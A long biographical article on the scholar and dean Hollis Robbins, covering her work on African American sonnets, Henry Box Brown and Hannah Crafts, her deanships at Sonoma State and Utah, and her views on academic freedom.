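# Hollis Robbins: literary scholar, humanities dean and writer on AI and universities

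## Who is Hollis Robbins, and what did she do before she became a dean?

Hollis Robbins (born 1963) is an American scholar of African American literature, a professor of English at the University of Utah and a writer on universities and artificial intelligence. She has twice served as a dean, at Sonoma State University in California from 2018 to 2022 and at Utah from 2022 to 2024. A dean runs a college or school within a university, including its budget, hiring and programs, and reports to the provost, the university's chief academic officer. People outside literary studies read her mostly for her essays on how AI is affecting colleges, many of which she publishes in her Substack newsletter, Anecdotal Value. She also writes and speaks on academic freedom, according to *Hollis Robbins*, a profile from Harvard's Hutchins Center, where she held a fellowship in 2025–26. Some of that wider audience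 found her earlier through her work on literature, which the economist Tyler Cowen featured in a 2019 interview about nineteenth-century life and books on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler.

Most of the record of Robbins's early career comes from her own recollections and from biographies that her employers posted. These are adequate sources for degrees and dates, but less reliable for judging how well things went.

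### From mathematics to literature

Robbins entered Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore in 1979, at sixteen, through a program for girls gifted at mathematics, which she planned to study. She also signed up for a humanities course under Richard Macksey. In Humanities Moments, a collection of recorded reminiscences, she describes walking into the seminar room to find the French theorist René Girard using the Epic of Gilgamesh to explain "mimetic desire," his theory that people copy their desires from others. Robbins, who knew only what she had read in Melville and Dickens, thought he was wrong, because the people in those books want "very strange things" and she could not imagine wanting to be like any of them. Her objection is not decisive, because Girard's theory concerns where characters get their desires, not whether a reader would share them, and one of his own leading examples was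 Don Quixote, who gets his very strange desires from books. But she tells the story as the origin of her career in the humanities.

Robbins told the Sonoma State Star, a student newspaper, that as an undergraduate she partied too much, skipped too many classes and rarely asked her teachers for advice. She finished her BA in 1983. From 1986 to 1988 she worked in marketing and promotions at The New Yorker, and in 1990 she earned a master's degree in public policy at Harvard. The next year she enrolled as a doctoral student in communication at Stanford, and she and Michael Rothman published an article in the *Journal of Gambling Studies* on how governments regulate gambling advertising. She did not earn a degree at Stanford. She worked in politics and public policy in California and Colorado, then went back to school to study literature, earning an MA in English from the University of Colorado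 Boulder in 1998 and a PhD from Princeton in 2003, when she was about forty.

Her dissertation was about how nineteenth-century British and American writers portrayed bureaucracy. The subject fits her policy degree and the period, when both countries began choosing civil servants by examination instead of patronage. She later gave a broader reason for choosing the nineteenth century. In Cunningham and Robbins's *A Conversation with the New Dean*, an interview from her arrival at Utah, she said that the era's scientific breakthroughs had made old questions more urgent, including what a human being is and which human beings count as citizens.

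Her dissertation did not help her on the job market, because English departments tend to hire by country and period, and hers covered both sides of the Atlantic. She told Pollak, Ganiy and Chapnick (2023) that the committees that turned her down said they liked her but could not tell whether she was an Americanist or a Victorianist. She never published the dissertation as a book, and she cites her own case when she urges graduate students to publish theirs. She had already found another specialty, though. While still a graduate student, she helped the Harvard scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. date a mid-nineteenth-century manuscript by spotting its allusions to the popular literature of the time, and she realized that the same kind of reading would be useful for other African American books of the period.

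### Two early articles

The interest in offices and officials outlived the dissertation, and it turns up in two articles on rather unlikely material.

In "The Emperor's New Critique" (*New Literary History*, 2003), Robbins interprets Hans Christian Andersen's 1837 fairy tale "The Emperor's New Clothes." Two swindlers offer an emperor a cloth that they say is invisible to anyone stupid or incompetent. He sends his officials to inspect the looms, and they all see nothing but pretend otherwise. Robbins observed that critics had mostly left the tale alone because its meaning seemed so plain. She argued that it plays out four disputes of Andersen's day: whether the state should appoint its servants on merit, what labor is worth, how far democratic power should extend, and how to judge art.

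The dispute over the civil service is the easiest of these to find in the plot. The cloth is a test of fitness for office, and every official lies to pass it. Andersen's change to his source gives her reading some support. In the medieval Spanish story behind the tale, the cloth is invisible to any man who is not the son of his presumed father, and Andersen replaced this test of birth with one of competence. The other disputes are harder to find, though the tale does have weavers who expect reward for labor that nobody can see, and a court that feels obliged to admire the result.

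Robbins located the story's appeal in its ending, where a child says that the emperor is wearing nothing and the conflict dissolves. She called this a "seductive resolution," a phrase that suggests she distrusted it. Naomi Wood of Kansas State University challenged the reading. Wood wrote that the argument might have seemed merely playful and provocative before the attacks of September 11, 2001. She drew a darker lesson from the tale, that the words in which people clothe their fears cannot protect them. Her objection concerns what the story means to a modern reader, so it does little to weaken Robbins's historical claim, which depends on what Andersen and his readers were arguing about in the 1830s. Robbins returned to the tale in 2017, again focusing on the officials, and compared the courtiers with men who claim not to see harassment at work.

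In *Fugitive Mail*, Robbins (2009) wrote about one of the most famous escapes from American slavery. On March 29, 1849, Henry Brown, an enslaved man in Richmond, Virginia, had two friends pack him into a wooden box about three feet long and send it by express to Philadelphia. He came out alive twenty-seven hours later, and as Henry "Box" Brown he toured America and England with the story. Literary scholars had read the box symbolically, as a coffin from which Brown rises or as the hold of a slave ship. Robbins complained that, apart from Brown's biographer Jeffrey Ruggles, none of the scholars she discussed had paid attention to the details of the company that carried him. One had credited the US Postal Service, which did not carry parcels until the 1910s. She proposed reading Brown's narrative as a first-hand account of a moment in postal history.

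Robbins starts that history in the summer of 1835, when Northern abolitionists began mailing antislavery tracts to ministers, officials and editors in the South, some 175,000 pieces at the height of the campaign. Federal law required postmasters to deliver the tracts, but several Southern states prohibited them. In Charleston, prominent citizens broke into the post office to destroy them. The Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, quietly let local postmasters suppress such material even though Congress had restated their duty to deliver it.

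Until the 1840s the recipient usually paid for a letter, and the charge depended on distance and the number of sheets, so a clerk had to look closely at each letter to work it out. A letter from Boston to Baltimore could cost thirty cents at a time when most wage workers earned between $5 and $15 a month. Reforms in 1845 and 1847 introduced cheap prepaid postage, at five cents per half ounce for distances up to three hundred miles, and between 1845 and 1850 the volume of mail rose by 66 percent, to sixty-nine million letters a year. The effect on privacy matters more to Robbins's argument, because clerks had little reason to examine a letter once its weight and a stamp settled the price. Private express firms offered even more privacy. Adams & Co., which carried Brown, promised never to look inside the boxes it shipped, and abolitionists used it to send their papers south.

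On this account, the handlers' treatment of a man as freight, which later critics deplored, is what saved him, because carriers who didn't care what a box contained also didn't care whether it contained a person. Robbins gives other examples. While hiding in a crawl space, Harriet Jacobs had letters posted from New York so that her master would look for her there. Anthony Burns, a fugitive imprisoned in Richmond in 1854, wrote to his lawyer in Boston and slipped the letters to Black passers-by under his window, who knew how to get them into the mail.

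Robbins also studied the text of Brown's narrative, which exists in two versions, one from 1849, ghostwritten by the white abolitionist Charles Stearns, and one that Brown published in England in 1851. Recent editors had preferred the second as closer to Brown's own voice, but Robbins saw no evidence that it was more accurate. In the 1851 version, a worker says it doesn't matter if they break everything in the box, since the railway company can afford to pay. Robbins pointed out that American railroads were struggling or losing money in 1849, and that the public did not think of them as rich until about 1851. She also noticed that Brown's repeated use of passive verbs ("was placed," "was carried") had led critics to overlook the men who placed and carried a load of about 250 pounds.

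Ruggles had found that Samuel Smith, the shoemaker who helped to box Brown up, was a gambler who sold lottery tickets. Selling them by mail was illegal, so Smith had his own reasons to value private parcels. In her footnote on this, Robbins cites an article on gambling advertising that she wrote in 1991, during her earlier career.

The article is convincing on how Brown got through but less so on what his contemporaries made of it. Robbins writes that his audience celebrated the delivery as a modern postal miracle, but she concedes in a note that reports of the journey did not mention Adams by name until 1872. She found warm praise for the firm in an abolitionist paper in 1854, but it was reprinted from the *New York Courier and Enquirer*. She suspects Brown of exaggerating his sufferings in his 1851 account, and he probably did, but the fall on his head and the cracking neck were already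 in the 1849 account. Her own evidence also shows that the mail's indifference to race had limits. Southern postmasters kept confiscating antislavery papers, and from 1802 Congress allowed only free whites to carry the mail. Still, the article found readers outside the journals. *Which Slave Mailed Himself to Freedom*, a popular retelling of the escape in The Root, calls her a "Henry Brown scholar."

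### Millsaps and Johns Hopkins

Much of the evidence in *Fugitive Mail* comes from old newspapers. Some of them, such as *The Colored American* and Frederick Douglass's *North Star*, belong to the Black press, the newspapers and magazines that African Americans have published for African American readers since the early nineteenth century. Robbins had worked on this material alongside her teaching jobs since 2004, when she became co-director, with Gates, of the Black Periodical Literature Project at Harvard.

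Robbins was an assistant professor of English at Millsaps College in Jackson, Mississippi, from 2004 to 2006. She taught Black poetry there and afterwards, and the shortage of theoretical work on the subject eventually gave her the idea for *Forms of Contention* (2020), her book on the African American sonnet.

In 2006 she returned to Johns Hopkins to join the humanities department at the Peabody Institute, the university's music conservatory, and she later chaired the department. Most of her students had come to learn to play, sing or compose. She taught *Moby-Dick* every spring. She dismisses the complaint that students can no longer read long books and says hers wanted worlds unlike the one they kept seeing on social media, though this is one teacher's impression from a selective university. Peabody's jazz students had to master formal music theory before they got to jazz, and she told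 Pollak and colleagues that the jazz players' sense of working inside a tradition resembled what she was finding among Black sonnet writers.

Robbins taught a class on film music with Thomas Dolby, the English electronic musician, and in 2015 published an article on the score of Quentin Tarantino's *Django Unchained*. In 2014 she contributed a chapter on *Dracula* and "social discoordination" to the collection *Economics of the Undead*.

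From 2014 to 2017 she also directed the Center for Africana Studies in the university's Krieger School of Arts & Sciences, while her home appointment remained at the conservatory. Africana studies draws on history, literature and the social sciences to study people of African descent, in Africa and elsewhere. Robbins sat on the faculty editorial board of the university's press from 2014 to 2018 and on the board of the Johns Hopkins Federal Credit Union, a $400 million institution, from 2011 to 2017. She won the alumni association's Excellence in Teaching Award in 2014. The University of Utah's *About Dean Hollis Robbins* lists a Johns Hopkins Discovery Award in 2015.

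She spent the 2017–18 academic year as a fellow of the National Humanities Center. There she finished the manuscript of *Forms of Contention* and published three essays in magazines and on websites, according to the center's *Hollis Robbins*. One essay, for the trade publication *Inside Higher Ed*, was about the film *Black Panther*, and another was about reading *Gone with the Wind* in China.

Accounts differ on when she left the Peabody, probably because of the fellowship. Some give 2017. Her University of Utah faculty biography, *Hollis Robbins*, gives 2018, and the University of California's speaker's profile, also titled *Hollis Robbins*, gives the same year for her departure from the Johns Hopkins faculty. The better date is 2018, because the National Humanities Center lists her under Johns Hopkins for the fellowship year.

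That year she left for Sonoma State, a public university. She told the Sonoma State Star that she left because young musicians and artists at Johns Hopkins were graduating with more than $100,000 in debt, which she called "an enterprise that I just couldn't continue with."

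## What does her scholarship on African American literature argue?

Robbins had just finished the manuscript of *Forms of Contention*, after ten years of work, when she moved to California in 2018. The University of Georgia Press published it in 2020, and it is still her only monograph. Her other books are editions and collections, most of which she prepared with Gates.

In both kinds of work, Robbins is mainly interested in how writers used what they read. She thinks the Black American poets who wrote sonnets were also reading one another, though critics have often treated their sonnets as a European inheritance. She thinks scholars missed this because so many of the poems had been forgotten.

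### The sonnet and its critics

A sonnet is a poem of fourteen lines, usually rhymed and, in English, usually of ten syllables to the line. In the Italian type the first eight lines, the octave, lay out a problem, and the last six, the sestet, respond to it. The change of direction between them is the turn, or volta. Shakespeare's type has three groups of four lines and a closing couplet, though the turn often still comes at the ninth line. The problem in early sonnets was typically unrequited love, but Robbins (2018), in *The Double-Voiced Form*, a podcast, stressed that the form is built around an argument, which makes it usable for politics. (She later used it to test AI models.)

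Many Black writers have distrusted the sonnet. Yargo quotes two of them in *Hollis Robbins, "Forms of Contention"*, his introduction to a podcast interview with her. Langston Hughes, the Harlem poet, thought Shakespeare's form was "no mold to express the life of Beale Street or Lenox Avenue," streets at the center of Black life in Memphis and Harlem. Ishmael Reed, a novelist and poet of a later generation, dismissed sonnets and odes as "the feeble pluckings of musky gentlemen and slaves of the metronome."

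Hughes's objection is harder to answer. The form comes with a regular beat and an elevated vocabulary, which may get in the way of a poet who wants to capture how people talk on Lenox Avenue. Reed makes the complaint political by using the word "slaves", since in his view a Black poet who writes in European meter is still serving someone else.

Hughes did not stick to his position, though. Robbins told Goldman, a Sonoma State literature professor who interviewed her about the book, that Hughes once assured the Cuban poet Nicolás Guillén that he had never written a sonnet. Hughes later published several good ones, and he included his own translations of Guillén's sonnets in the 1949 anthology he edited with Arna Bontemps.

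### How a tradition went missing

In *Forms of Contention*, Robbins (2020) argues that sonnet writing is central to African American poetry. Her case starts with where the poems appeared. Few Black poets could get a book published before the end of the nineteenth century. George Moses Horton and Frances E. W. Harper were exceptions, though Harper does not seem to have published any sonnets. Robbins told Goldman that until the 1880s and 1890s, sonnets by African Americans appeared almost exclusively in Black newspapers. Many were printed only once.

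Newspapers went on printing sonnets well into the twentieth century. After Tutankhamun's tomb was opened in the 1920s, Black papers emphasized that the king was African, while white papers, as Robbins tells it, treated him as a noble Egyptian rather than an African. Black poets wrote sonnets about him that she finds hilarious. She also found early sonnets by Gwendolyn Brooks in the *Chicago Defender* that Brooks never collected. Digital archives have made such finds much easier. Robbins told Pollak and colleagues that she copied out or photographed every sonnet she came across, which is a good way to build a collection but not to measure how common sonnets were.

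Robbins also examines the African American canon, the works that anthologies, critics and courses treat as important. In the 1960s the Black Arts movement, led by the poet Amiri Baraka, called for poetry that took its forms from Black speech and music. Editors and critics dropped much of the earlier formal verse as too "traditional." Robbins calls building a canon in opposition "a fine political step," but she thinks the literature itself was neglected in the process.

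After that, anyone who came across a sonnet by a Black poet had probably read Shakespeare's sonnets at school but none by Paul Laurence Dunbar, the most important Black sonnet writer of the 1890s, and so could recognize only European influence. Robbins thinks poets have the same blind spot. She cites a 2007 interview in which Camille Dungy said that the speakers of her "rogue sonnets" work with traditions "handed to them," and then named Wordsworth, Shakespeare and Shelley. Robbins asked whether Dungy could imagine Dunbar or Brooks handing her the rules instead. The question is fair, but a poet's remarks in one interview are weak evidence of what she has read.

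This account probably puts too much blame on the 1960s. Hughes had objected to the sonnet decades earlier, and Robbins says that James Weldon Johnson "damned" Dunbar "with faint praise" in 1922, in the first major anthology of Black poetry. The Black Arts critics seem to have let an old suspicion of the form guide which poems they recommended. Anthologists have since become more willing to include sonnets. Robbins, recommending books on Black poetry for a readers' website, counted almost forty in Kevin Young's 2020 Library of America anthology, but complained that he should have included at least one of Dunbar's great ones.

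### Why the sonnet?

Robbins argues that the sonnet appealed to Black poets because it is double-voiced. A poet can use the same words to speak within an inherited tradition and to contest it. She connects this with what W. E. B. Du Bois called "double consciousness," the experience of seeing oneself through the eyes of a hostile society as well as one's own. She adds that sonnets had used the language of bondage and freedom for centuries, usually as a metaphor for love, and that Black American poets could use it literally.

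Her leading example of protest is Claude McKay's "If We Must Die," published in the summer of 1919, when white mobs attacked Black people in cities across the United States. The poem has the rhyme scheme of a Shakespearean sonnet. In the first eight lines, the speaker pleads that if he and his companions must die, they die nobly and not "like hogs / Hunted and penned." In the ninth line, he addresses them with "O kinsmen!" and turns from how to die to how to fight. In the last line, they are "pressed to the wall, dying, but fighting back!"

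*Forms of Contention*, a Marginal Revolution blog post on the book, quotes her reading of the poem. Robbins argues that the poem's power comes from the tension between its measured, rhyming lines and its brutal words, and that the rage is more potent because the form is "straining to contain it." She also contrasts the octave's exclamation points and enjambments (sentences that run over the ends of lines) with the sestet's "more deliberate and determined pace."

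The line endings support her claim about pace. In the octave McKay runs three lines straight into the next ("hogs / Hunted," "shed / In vain," "defy / Shall be constrained"), while every line of the sestet ends on a punctuation mark. The exclamation points do not support her claim, because most of them are in the sestet. No one can test whether the form makes the rage stronger, because McKay never wrote a free-verse version to compare. But her reading does answer Hughes, at least for this poem, because a form that fits its subject badly can be useful to a poet who wants readers to feel the bad fit.

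Robbins kept returning to Dunbar's "Robert Gould Shaw" when she asked herself why anyone would choose a sonnet. Shaw was the white colonel of a Black regiment who died leading it in the Civil War. Dunbar addresses him in the archaic language of a public tribute, then concludes that Shaw and his men died "in vain." He was writing at the end of the nineteenth century, when the hopes of Reconstruction had collapsed and lynching was widespread. Robbins says the choice of form "has to be ironic." That is too strong, because poets had long used sonnets to honor public men and Dunbar may have just picked the usual form. The ending supports a weaker version of her claim, since readers who expect praise find a judgment of Dunbar's own time.

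Later poets took more liberties. Brooks wrote a series about soldiers, "Gay Chaps at the Bar," in what she called off-rhyme sonnets. Terrance Hayes's "Sonnet" (2002) is the line "We sliced the watermelon into smiles" repeated fourteen times. Hayes keeps the meter and the number of lines but drops the argument and the turn, and he fills the form with a racist stereotype. Robbins also finds the sonnet in poems that do not look like sonnets, including Baraka's "The Turncoat." She maintains that Baraka knew the form "down cold" and took it apart, so readers who recognize the sonnet in the poem read it differently. If she is right, Baraka learned a good deal from formal verse, though he did more than any other writer to push it out of the canon.

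### What scholars asked her

The endorsements on the publisher's page are warm but give little evidence of whether the argument holds up. Yargo, a scholar of early modern literature at Boston College, is a more independent reader. He writes that the book "captures the complexity and longevity of a vibrant tradition" and opens new directions for scholars who study literary form together with African American culture, but he was introducing a guest and raised no objections. The best questions came from Zoë Pollak, Helen Ganiy and Max Chapnick, three literary scholars who interviewed her in January 2023.

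Pollak asked what a "Black sonnet" is. Robbins replied that it is more than a sonnet by a Black poet, because it "in some way situates itself in the genealogy of Black sonnet writing." This makes the book's thesis that Black sonnets influenced one another partly true by definition, since only poems that respond to earlier Black sonnets count. The case therefore has to rest on particular poets, and Robbins has evidence for some of them. Sterling Brown and Brooks both talked about Dunbar, Countee Cullen knew what McKay was doing, and she traces McKay's influence on Marcus Christian, a much less famous poet. Influence is harder to show among the newspaper poets, because two sonnets appearing in the same paper does not mean that one poet had read the other.

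Ganiy took up the book's claim that Black poets have made the sonnet their own, so that it now belongs to Black art as much as jazz does. She pointed out that most people think improvisation is the essence of jazz, and that free verse might be the more innovative choice for a poet. Robbins replied that Peabody's jazz students learned theory first, and she compared Baraka with Picasso, who learned to paint representationally before he broke the rules. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks form and innovation are opposites, but it doesn't show that a poet needs the sonnet in particular, since a young Black poet today could get the same discipline from the blues.

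In her book's description on the readers' website, Robbins goes further, arguing that the sonnet "should no longer be considered a European form" because some of its best recent practitioners have been Black. That conclusion doesn't follow, because who writes a form best now doesn't change where it came from. The book's argument requires only the weaker claim that Black poets had Black models as well as European ones.

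She left open how much they took from each. While she was writing, Milton specialists told her she had to deal with how well McKay knew Milton, and scholars of Black literature told her she was neglecting McKay's work at a Marxist magazine. She could not see how to satisfy both groups, so she put their questions aside and concentrated on form. This was a sensible way to finish a book, but it means she can show that European influence is only part of the explanation without being able to say how large a part.

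Pollak also wondered whether the tradition had to be about oppression. She cited Toni Morrison, who had refused to let the white gaze dominate her novels. Robbins replied mostly about Baraka and the universities. She might have answered better with the Tutankhamun poems, which suggest that Black poets writing for Black newspapers sometimes used the sonnet to have fun.

Timo Müller saw the same gap and was writing *The African American Sonnet* while Robbins was writing her book. His came out in 2018, two years before hers, and she endorsed it. According to Robbins, both of them concluded that Dunbar's sonnets deserve much more attention. Because they reached that view separately, their agreement supports it better than any endorsement would.

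### Hannah Crafts and the work with Gates

Robbins dedicated *Forms of Contention* to Gates because he had encouraged her interest in influence from their first collaboration. In 2001 Gates paid $8,500 at auction for a handwritten novel, *The Bondwoman's Narrative*, signed by "Hannah Crafts," who described herself as a fugitive slave from North Carolina. If that description was true, this was the first known novel by an enslaved or formerly enslaved woman. In February 2002 he published extracts in *The New Yorker* and argued that some were vivid enough to suggest first-hand experience.

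Two of those extracts came from Dickens. In *Every single one matters*, a review in the *London Review of Books*, Showalter and Showalter set the passages side by side. The opening of *Bleak House* has "Fog everywhere. Fog up the river," and Crafts wrote "Gloom everywhere. Gloom up the Potomac." Crafts also adapted Dickens's description of a London slum to describe the cabins where field slaves slept. Robbins recognized the source and called a friend at the magazine, and by that evening she was talking to Gates.

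Her discovery helped to date the manuscript, since Dickens published *Bleak House* in installments in 1852 and 1853. It also weakened part of Gates's case, because a passage adapted from Dickens is poor evidence that its author had seen a Washington winter. And it strengthened the old doubt about whether a woman held in slavery would have had the chance to study the latest English fiction. Forensic tests put the manuscript between 1853 and 1861, but as the Showalters pointed out, Gates could not prove that its author was Black, had been a slave, or was even a woman.

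*In Search of Hannah Crafts* (Gates and Robbins, 2004) collects twenty-two essays on Crafts's novel. Robbins's own essay is about Crafts's use of *Bleak House*. She views the borrowing as a rewriting of Dickens, not plagiarism, and says Dickens scholars have since become interested in what they can learn from Crafts's version about class and squalor in the original. The collection also includes a skeptic, the North Carolina historian Thomas Parramore, who did not believe that an enslaved woman had written the novel.

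In 2003 Robbins recruited Gregg Hecimovich, a specialist in Victorian fiction who taught near one of the plantations in the story, to search local archives. Harvard Gazette's *Solving a mystery of 19th-century literary history* (2023) reports that he expected to find that the author was a white niece of the slaveholder John Hill Wheeler's wife. He went through Parramore's sources and found that he could refute each of Parramore's objections. In 2013 he named the author as Hannah Bond, a highly literate woman whom Wheeler had enslaved. Document experts matched the manuscript's paper to paper that the Wheeler household used in 1856 and 1857.

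Hecimovich also found a way Bond could have encountered Dickens's work. Schoolgirls who boarded in the house of an earlier owner had to memorize parts of *Bleak House*. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepted the identification but noted that the recitations are speculation, as is much else in Hecimovich's biography of Bond. The paper and the Wheeler connection are much firmer evidence.

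Recovering a text usually means going through old newspapers and magazines, transcribing what is there, working out who wrote it and explaining what readers at the time would have known. Robbins and Gates's Black Periodical Literature Project does this for fiction and poetry in the Black press. Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel was already famous, so in their edition, *The Annotated Uncle Tom's Cabin* (2006), they only had to do the explaining. For *The Portable Nineteenth-Century African American Women Writers* (2017), a Penguin anthology that NPR named among the year's best books, they also had to choose which works to include. Anthologists help to make a canon. Robbins accuses earlier editors of failing to do this for sonnets, and in this book she was doing it for prose and poetry by women.

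### Three unfinished books

The Hutchins Center at Harvard, which Gates directs, made Robbins a fellow for 2025–26 to complete three projects. One is *Black Sonnets*, for Yale University Press, which the center describes as the first anthology of African American sonnets. She originally planned to publish it alongside *Forms of Contention*, and in 2023 she said of the poems she had held back, "I don't know what to do with them." Another project is *Hannah Crafts: Discovered!*, a collection of new scholarship on *The Bondwoman's Narrative*. It will be the first collection she has edited on the novel since Hecimovich identified its author.

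The third is a study of the poet Robert Hayden and his influences, for Penguin. Hayden is an obvious subject for her because he wrote a fourteen-line poem in honor of Frederick Douglass, and because younger Black writers attacked him at a 1966 conference at Fisk University for insisting that he was a poet first and a Black poet second. None of the three books seems to have come out by December 2026.

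## What did she do as dean at Sonoma State and Utah?

Robbins became dean of the School of Arts and Humanities at Sonoma State, a campus of the public California State University system about fifty miles north of San Francisco, on June 28, 2018. She had left Johns Hopkins because of the debts its young artists were taking on. Soon after she arrived, she told the student paper, the Sonoma State Star, that the taxpayers "deserve the most bang for their buck," and that before a hard decision she would ask whether it was ethical and whether it served them. Her main goal for the school's ten departments was "outward excellence," meaning showing the public their best work. She expected to stay for the long term but left after four years.

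Most accounts of what she accomplished at Sonoma State come from Robbins or from universities announcing her appointments, and neither had much reason to mention failures. When she left, she named nine faculty members the school had recruited during her tenure, in fields from studio art to Chicano and Latino studies. According to the University of Utah's *The College of Humanities Announces New Dean* (2021), she supported the recruitment of seven faculty members of color and worked with faculty on a new Media Innovation Lab and an alumni board for the Hutchins School, Sonoma State's interdisciplinary liberal arts program.

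According to her official biography at the University of Utah, she raised more than $4 million for programs that support undergraduates. The 2021 announcement describes the money as "major gifts and pledges," raised in a single year for scholarships, an endowed professorship and film equipment. Sonoma State may have received less than the full sum if some pledges went unpaid. A grant from the Manitou Fund paid for the film equipment, and once the Covid shutdown ended, students began training in a studio with green screens, edit suites and a recording booth.

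### The major that wasn't there

When Robbins left in 2022, she told the Sonoma State Star that her proudest accomplishment was creating two majors, Native American Studies and Cinematic Arts and Technology, though only the second seems to have enrolled any students.

Sonoma State has had a minor in Native American Studies since 1979, when the scholar and activist Ed Castillo helped establish it. According to the university's *History* of the program, its staff worked with the Kashia Band of Pomo Indians and the band's elementary school during Robbins's last two years at the university, and its chair in 2021–22 focused on building up the program.

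A dean can encourage a new major and find money for it, but many other people have to agree. Sonoma State University's *Program Proposals* sets out the current rules. The campus first asks the state system's trustees to approve the idea of the degree. Faculty then write the full proposal and take it through the campus committees and the accreditor, and the system's Chancellor's Office makes the final decision. The campus then has two years to enroll its first students. A department that wants to turn a smaller program into a full degree must also report several years of enrollment and chart where in the curriculum students first meet, develop and master each "learning outcome," the university's term for what students should be able to do by the end.

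Native American Studies does not appear to have become a bachelor's degree. In September 2024 Sonoma State University listed it only as a minor. In January 2025 the university, which expected a deficit of $23.9 million, announced that it would lay off faculty and close departments. Its *2025-26 Instructional Budget Reduction Plan* (2025) lists more than twenty degree programs to eliminate. Native American Studies is not among them, presumably because there was no degree to cut. The August 2026 list of degrees from the university's accreditor, WSCUC (*Sonoma State University*), doesn't include a bachelor's in the subject either. The cuts can't explain its absence, because the list still includes philosophy, economics and other majors that the university planned to eliminate.

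So the claim in her Utah biography that she "established a new major in Native American Studies" is probably wrong. According to the 2021 announcement, she worked with faculty to re-establish the *department*, which fits the budget plan's mention of an existing Native American Studies department. Robbins may have been counting a proposal that was still awaiting approval when she left. In May 2026 she told Jay Caspian Kang of The New Yorker that she "was trying to get" the subject to be a major.

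She told him about a lunch she had at that time with a professor from another university. The professor described a Native woman who was important locally a hundred years ago, and said that part of the trouble with Native American Studies was that "we can't standardize it." Robbins replied that she didn't know who the Native American Harriet Tubman was, meaning a figure as widely known as the woman who escaped slavery and led others out of it. The professor said this was because there are "a thousand Native Harriet Tubmans."

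Robbins tells the story to show that some knowledge belongs to one place, and she later based an argument about AI on that idea. The story is less convincing as an explanation of what happened to the major. Cal Poly Humboldt, in the same state system, offers a bachelor's degree in Native American Studies, so the subject can get through the approvals. Learning outcomes can also be vague enough to leave room for local material. Sonoma State's own program asks students to examine particular regions, "such as the Native cultures of Northern California." The professor's point is stronger for students who change colleges, since a course on the Pomo can't replace one on the peoples around San Diego. The 2025 plan adds to this problem by requiring every bachelor's degree to line up with a standard two-year transfer degree.

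The plan also merges Native American Studies with two other departments into a single Ethnic Studies department with one major. The Native American Studies minor survived, and in 2026 Sonoma State University's *Native American Studies Program* still directed students to it.

Cinematic Arts and Technology has done much better. The accreditor dates the degree to 2023, the year after Robbins left, so she helped plan it but was gone when it opened. The 2025 plan kept the degree, with instructions for the department to keep adding students, and WSCUC's *Cinematic Arts and Technology* records an online version from 2026. The university marked the philosophy, art history, and theater and dance departments for closure. Falling enrollment and a budget deficit were already problems when Robbins left. Her interim successor, Edward Beebout, talked about both in his first interview, and a dean of arts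 and humanities has little control over either.

### Great Books at Utah

Robbins started a larger job at Utah on July 1, 2022. The College of Humanities had seven departments and 24 majors, and it awarded a fifth of the university's diplomas. *Message From the Dean*, her opening letter to the college, listed her goals as more majors, more research funding for students and faculty, a good start in life for graduate students, a higher national and international profile, and support for courses that the faculty wanted to create. She promised "more specifics soon" but set no targets, so it is hard to say how far she got with most of these goals.

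The clearest result of Robbins's work as dean is a Great Books course for first-year students at Utah, which started in fall 2023. She had taught in a Great Books program at Johns Hopkins that opened every year with the *Odyssey*, and she began planning Utah's in August 2022, her second month there. Seven professors, one from each department, each taught a book for about two weeks, with lectures for everyone and small discussion groups. The first list included Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Kafka's *The Trial*, Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway* and, for linguistics, Nora Ellen Groce's 1985 study *Everyone Here Spoke Sign Language*.

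Her reasons had more to do with staffing than with the classics. She told The Daily Utah Chronicle (2023) that professors usually prefer to teach advanced seminars, so new students rarely meet the best of them. The course also counted toward general education, the broad introductory courses US colleges require of all students, and she hoped some who took it to meet that requirement would go on to major in the humanities.

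In *Aliens, Tyrants, Greek Tragedy, Social Media, Racial Tensions*, a University of Utah article on the 2024 course, Robbins says that the greatest books are those with "a discernible impact on other books and fields of study." One would expect that definition from a scholar of literary influence, and *Antigone* and *Richard III*, both on the 2024 list, easily meet it. Robbins called Raymond Hickey's *Life and Language Beyond Earth* "newly influential" when it had been out for about a year, which stretches the definition a good deal. A linguist taught Hickey's book, and the aim of showing new students the range of the college's fields probably shaped the list more than any theory of greatness did.

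*An Evening with Great Books features old and new classics* (Carson, 2024), an article for the university's humanities center, describes the course as popular. The college added a second course, Great Science Books, after the first semester went well. This is some evidence of demand, but it does not show whether the course produced more humanities majors, which was one of its aims.

### What a dean owes a controversial professor

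Robbins was interested in campus speech before she reached Utah. Sonoma State University's *Dean Hollis Robbins publishes essay in the Chronicle of Higher Education* (2022) describes her article on Mario Savio, a leader of the Free Speech Movement at Berkeley in the 1960s. Savio taught at Sonoma State in the 1990s as an adjunct, a lecturer without tenure.

In November 2022 Robbins spoke at a conference on academic freedom at Stanford, where she was the only dean on the program. She said, "I think things are going pretty well." The organizers, by contrast, believed academic freedom was under greater threat than it had been for decades, and several speakers had lost jobs or friends over their views.

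She explained herself that month in an essay for *Inside Higher Ed*, *Thoughts on Stanford's academic freedom conference* (Robbins, 2022), where she complains that too many panelists treated academic freedom and free speech as one thing. She argues that free speech is a political right that everyone in the United States has, while academic freedom belongs to universities and exists so that scholars can find things out. She takes her definition of academic freedom from the American Association of University Professors, which in 1915 divided it into freedom of research, freedom of teaching, and freedom to speak and act outside the university.

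The last of these is the hardest for a dean to deal with. If people demand that the university fire a professor for something she said in public, the dean may be able to protect her job but can't quiet "an angry Twitter mob," because the mob has free speech too. Robbins thought that most of the suffering she heard about at Stanford came from other people's speech, not from violations of academic freedom. On this view, university leaders owe their faculty enforcement, without which "there can be no academic freedom." They can't promise to shield anyone from criticism, although she hoped that colleagues might behave more like a baseball team, whose players stand by a teammate after a bad error.

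Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE and shared a panel with her, answered with counts of attempts to get professors fired, according to Quillette's *A Report From the Stanford Academic Freedom Conference* (2023). He cited twenty-one at Stanford since 2014, three of them successful, and about 800 nationally over eight years. He compared this with the 100 to 130 professors fired for communist sympathies between 1947 and 1957. Elizabeth Weiss, the anthropologist who wrote the report, was not neutral, since Robbins's essay had criticized her talk against returning Native American remains to tribes.

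The comparison with the 1950s is unfair as Weiss reports it, because it sets attempts against actual firings. Robbins's distinction also excludes some of the 800, but not all, since students who sign a petition against a professor are using their own free speech. Once a university opens an investigation in response to the petition, it is using its power over someone's job, and academic freedom should limit that power. Robbins partly concedes this when she praises FIRE for helping faculty through "bewildering, official processes," and admits that a dean may not know that another office has received a complaint.

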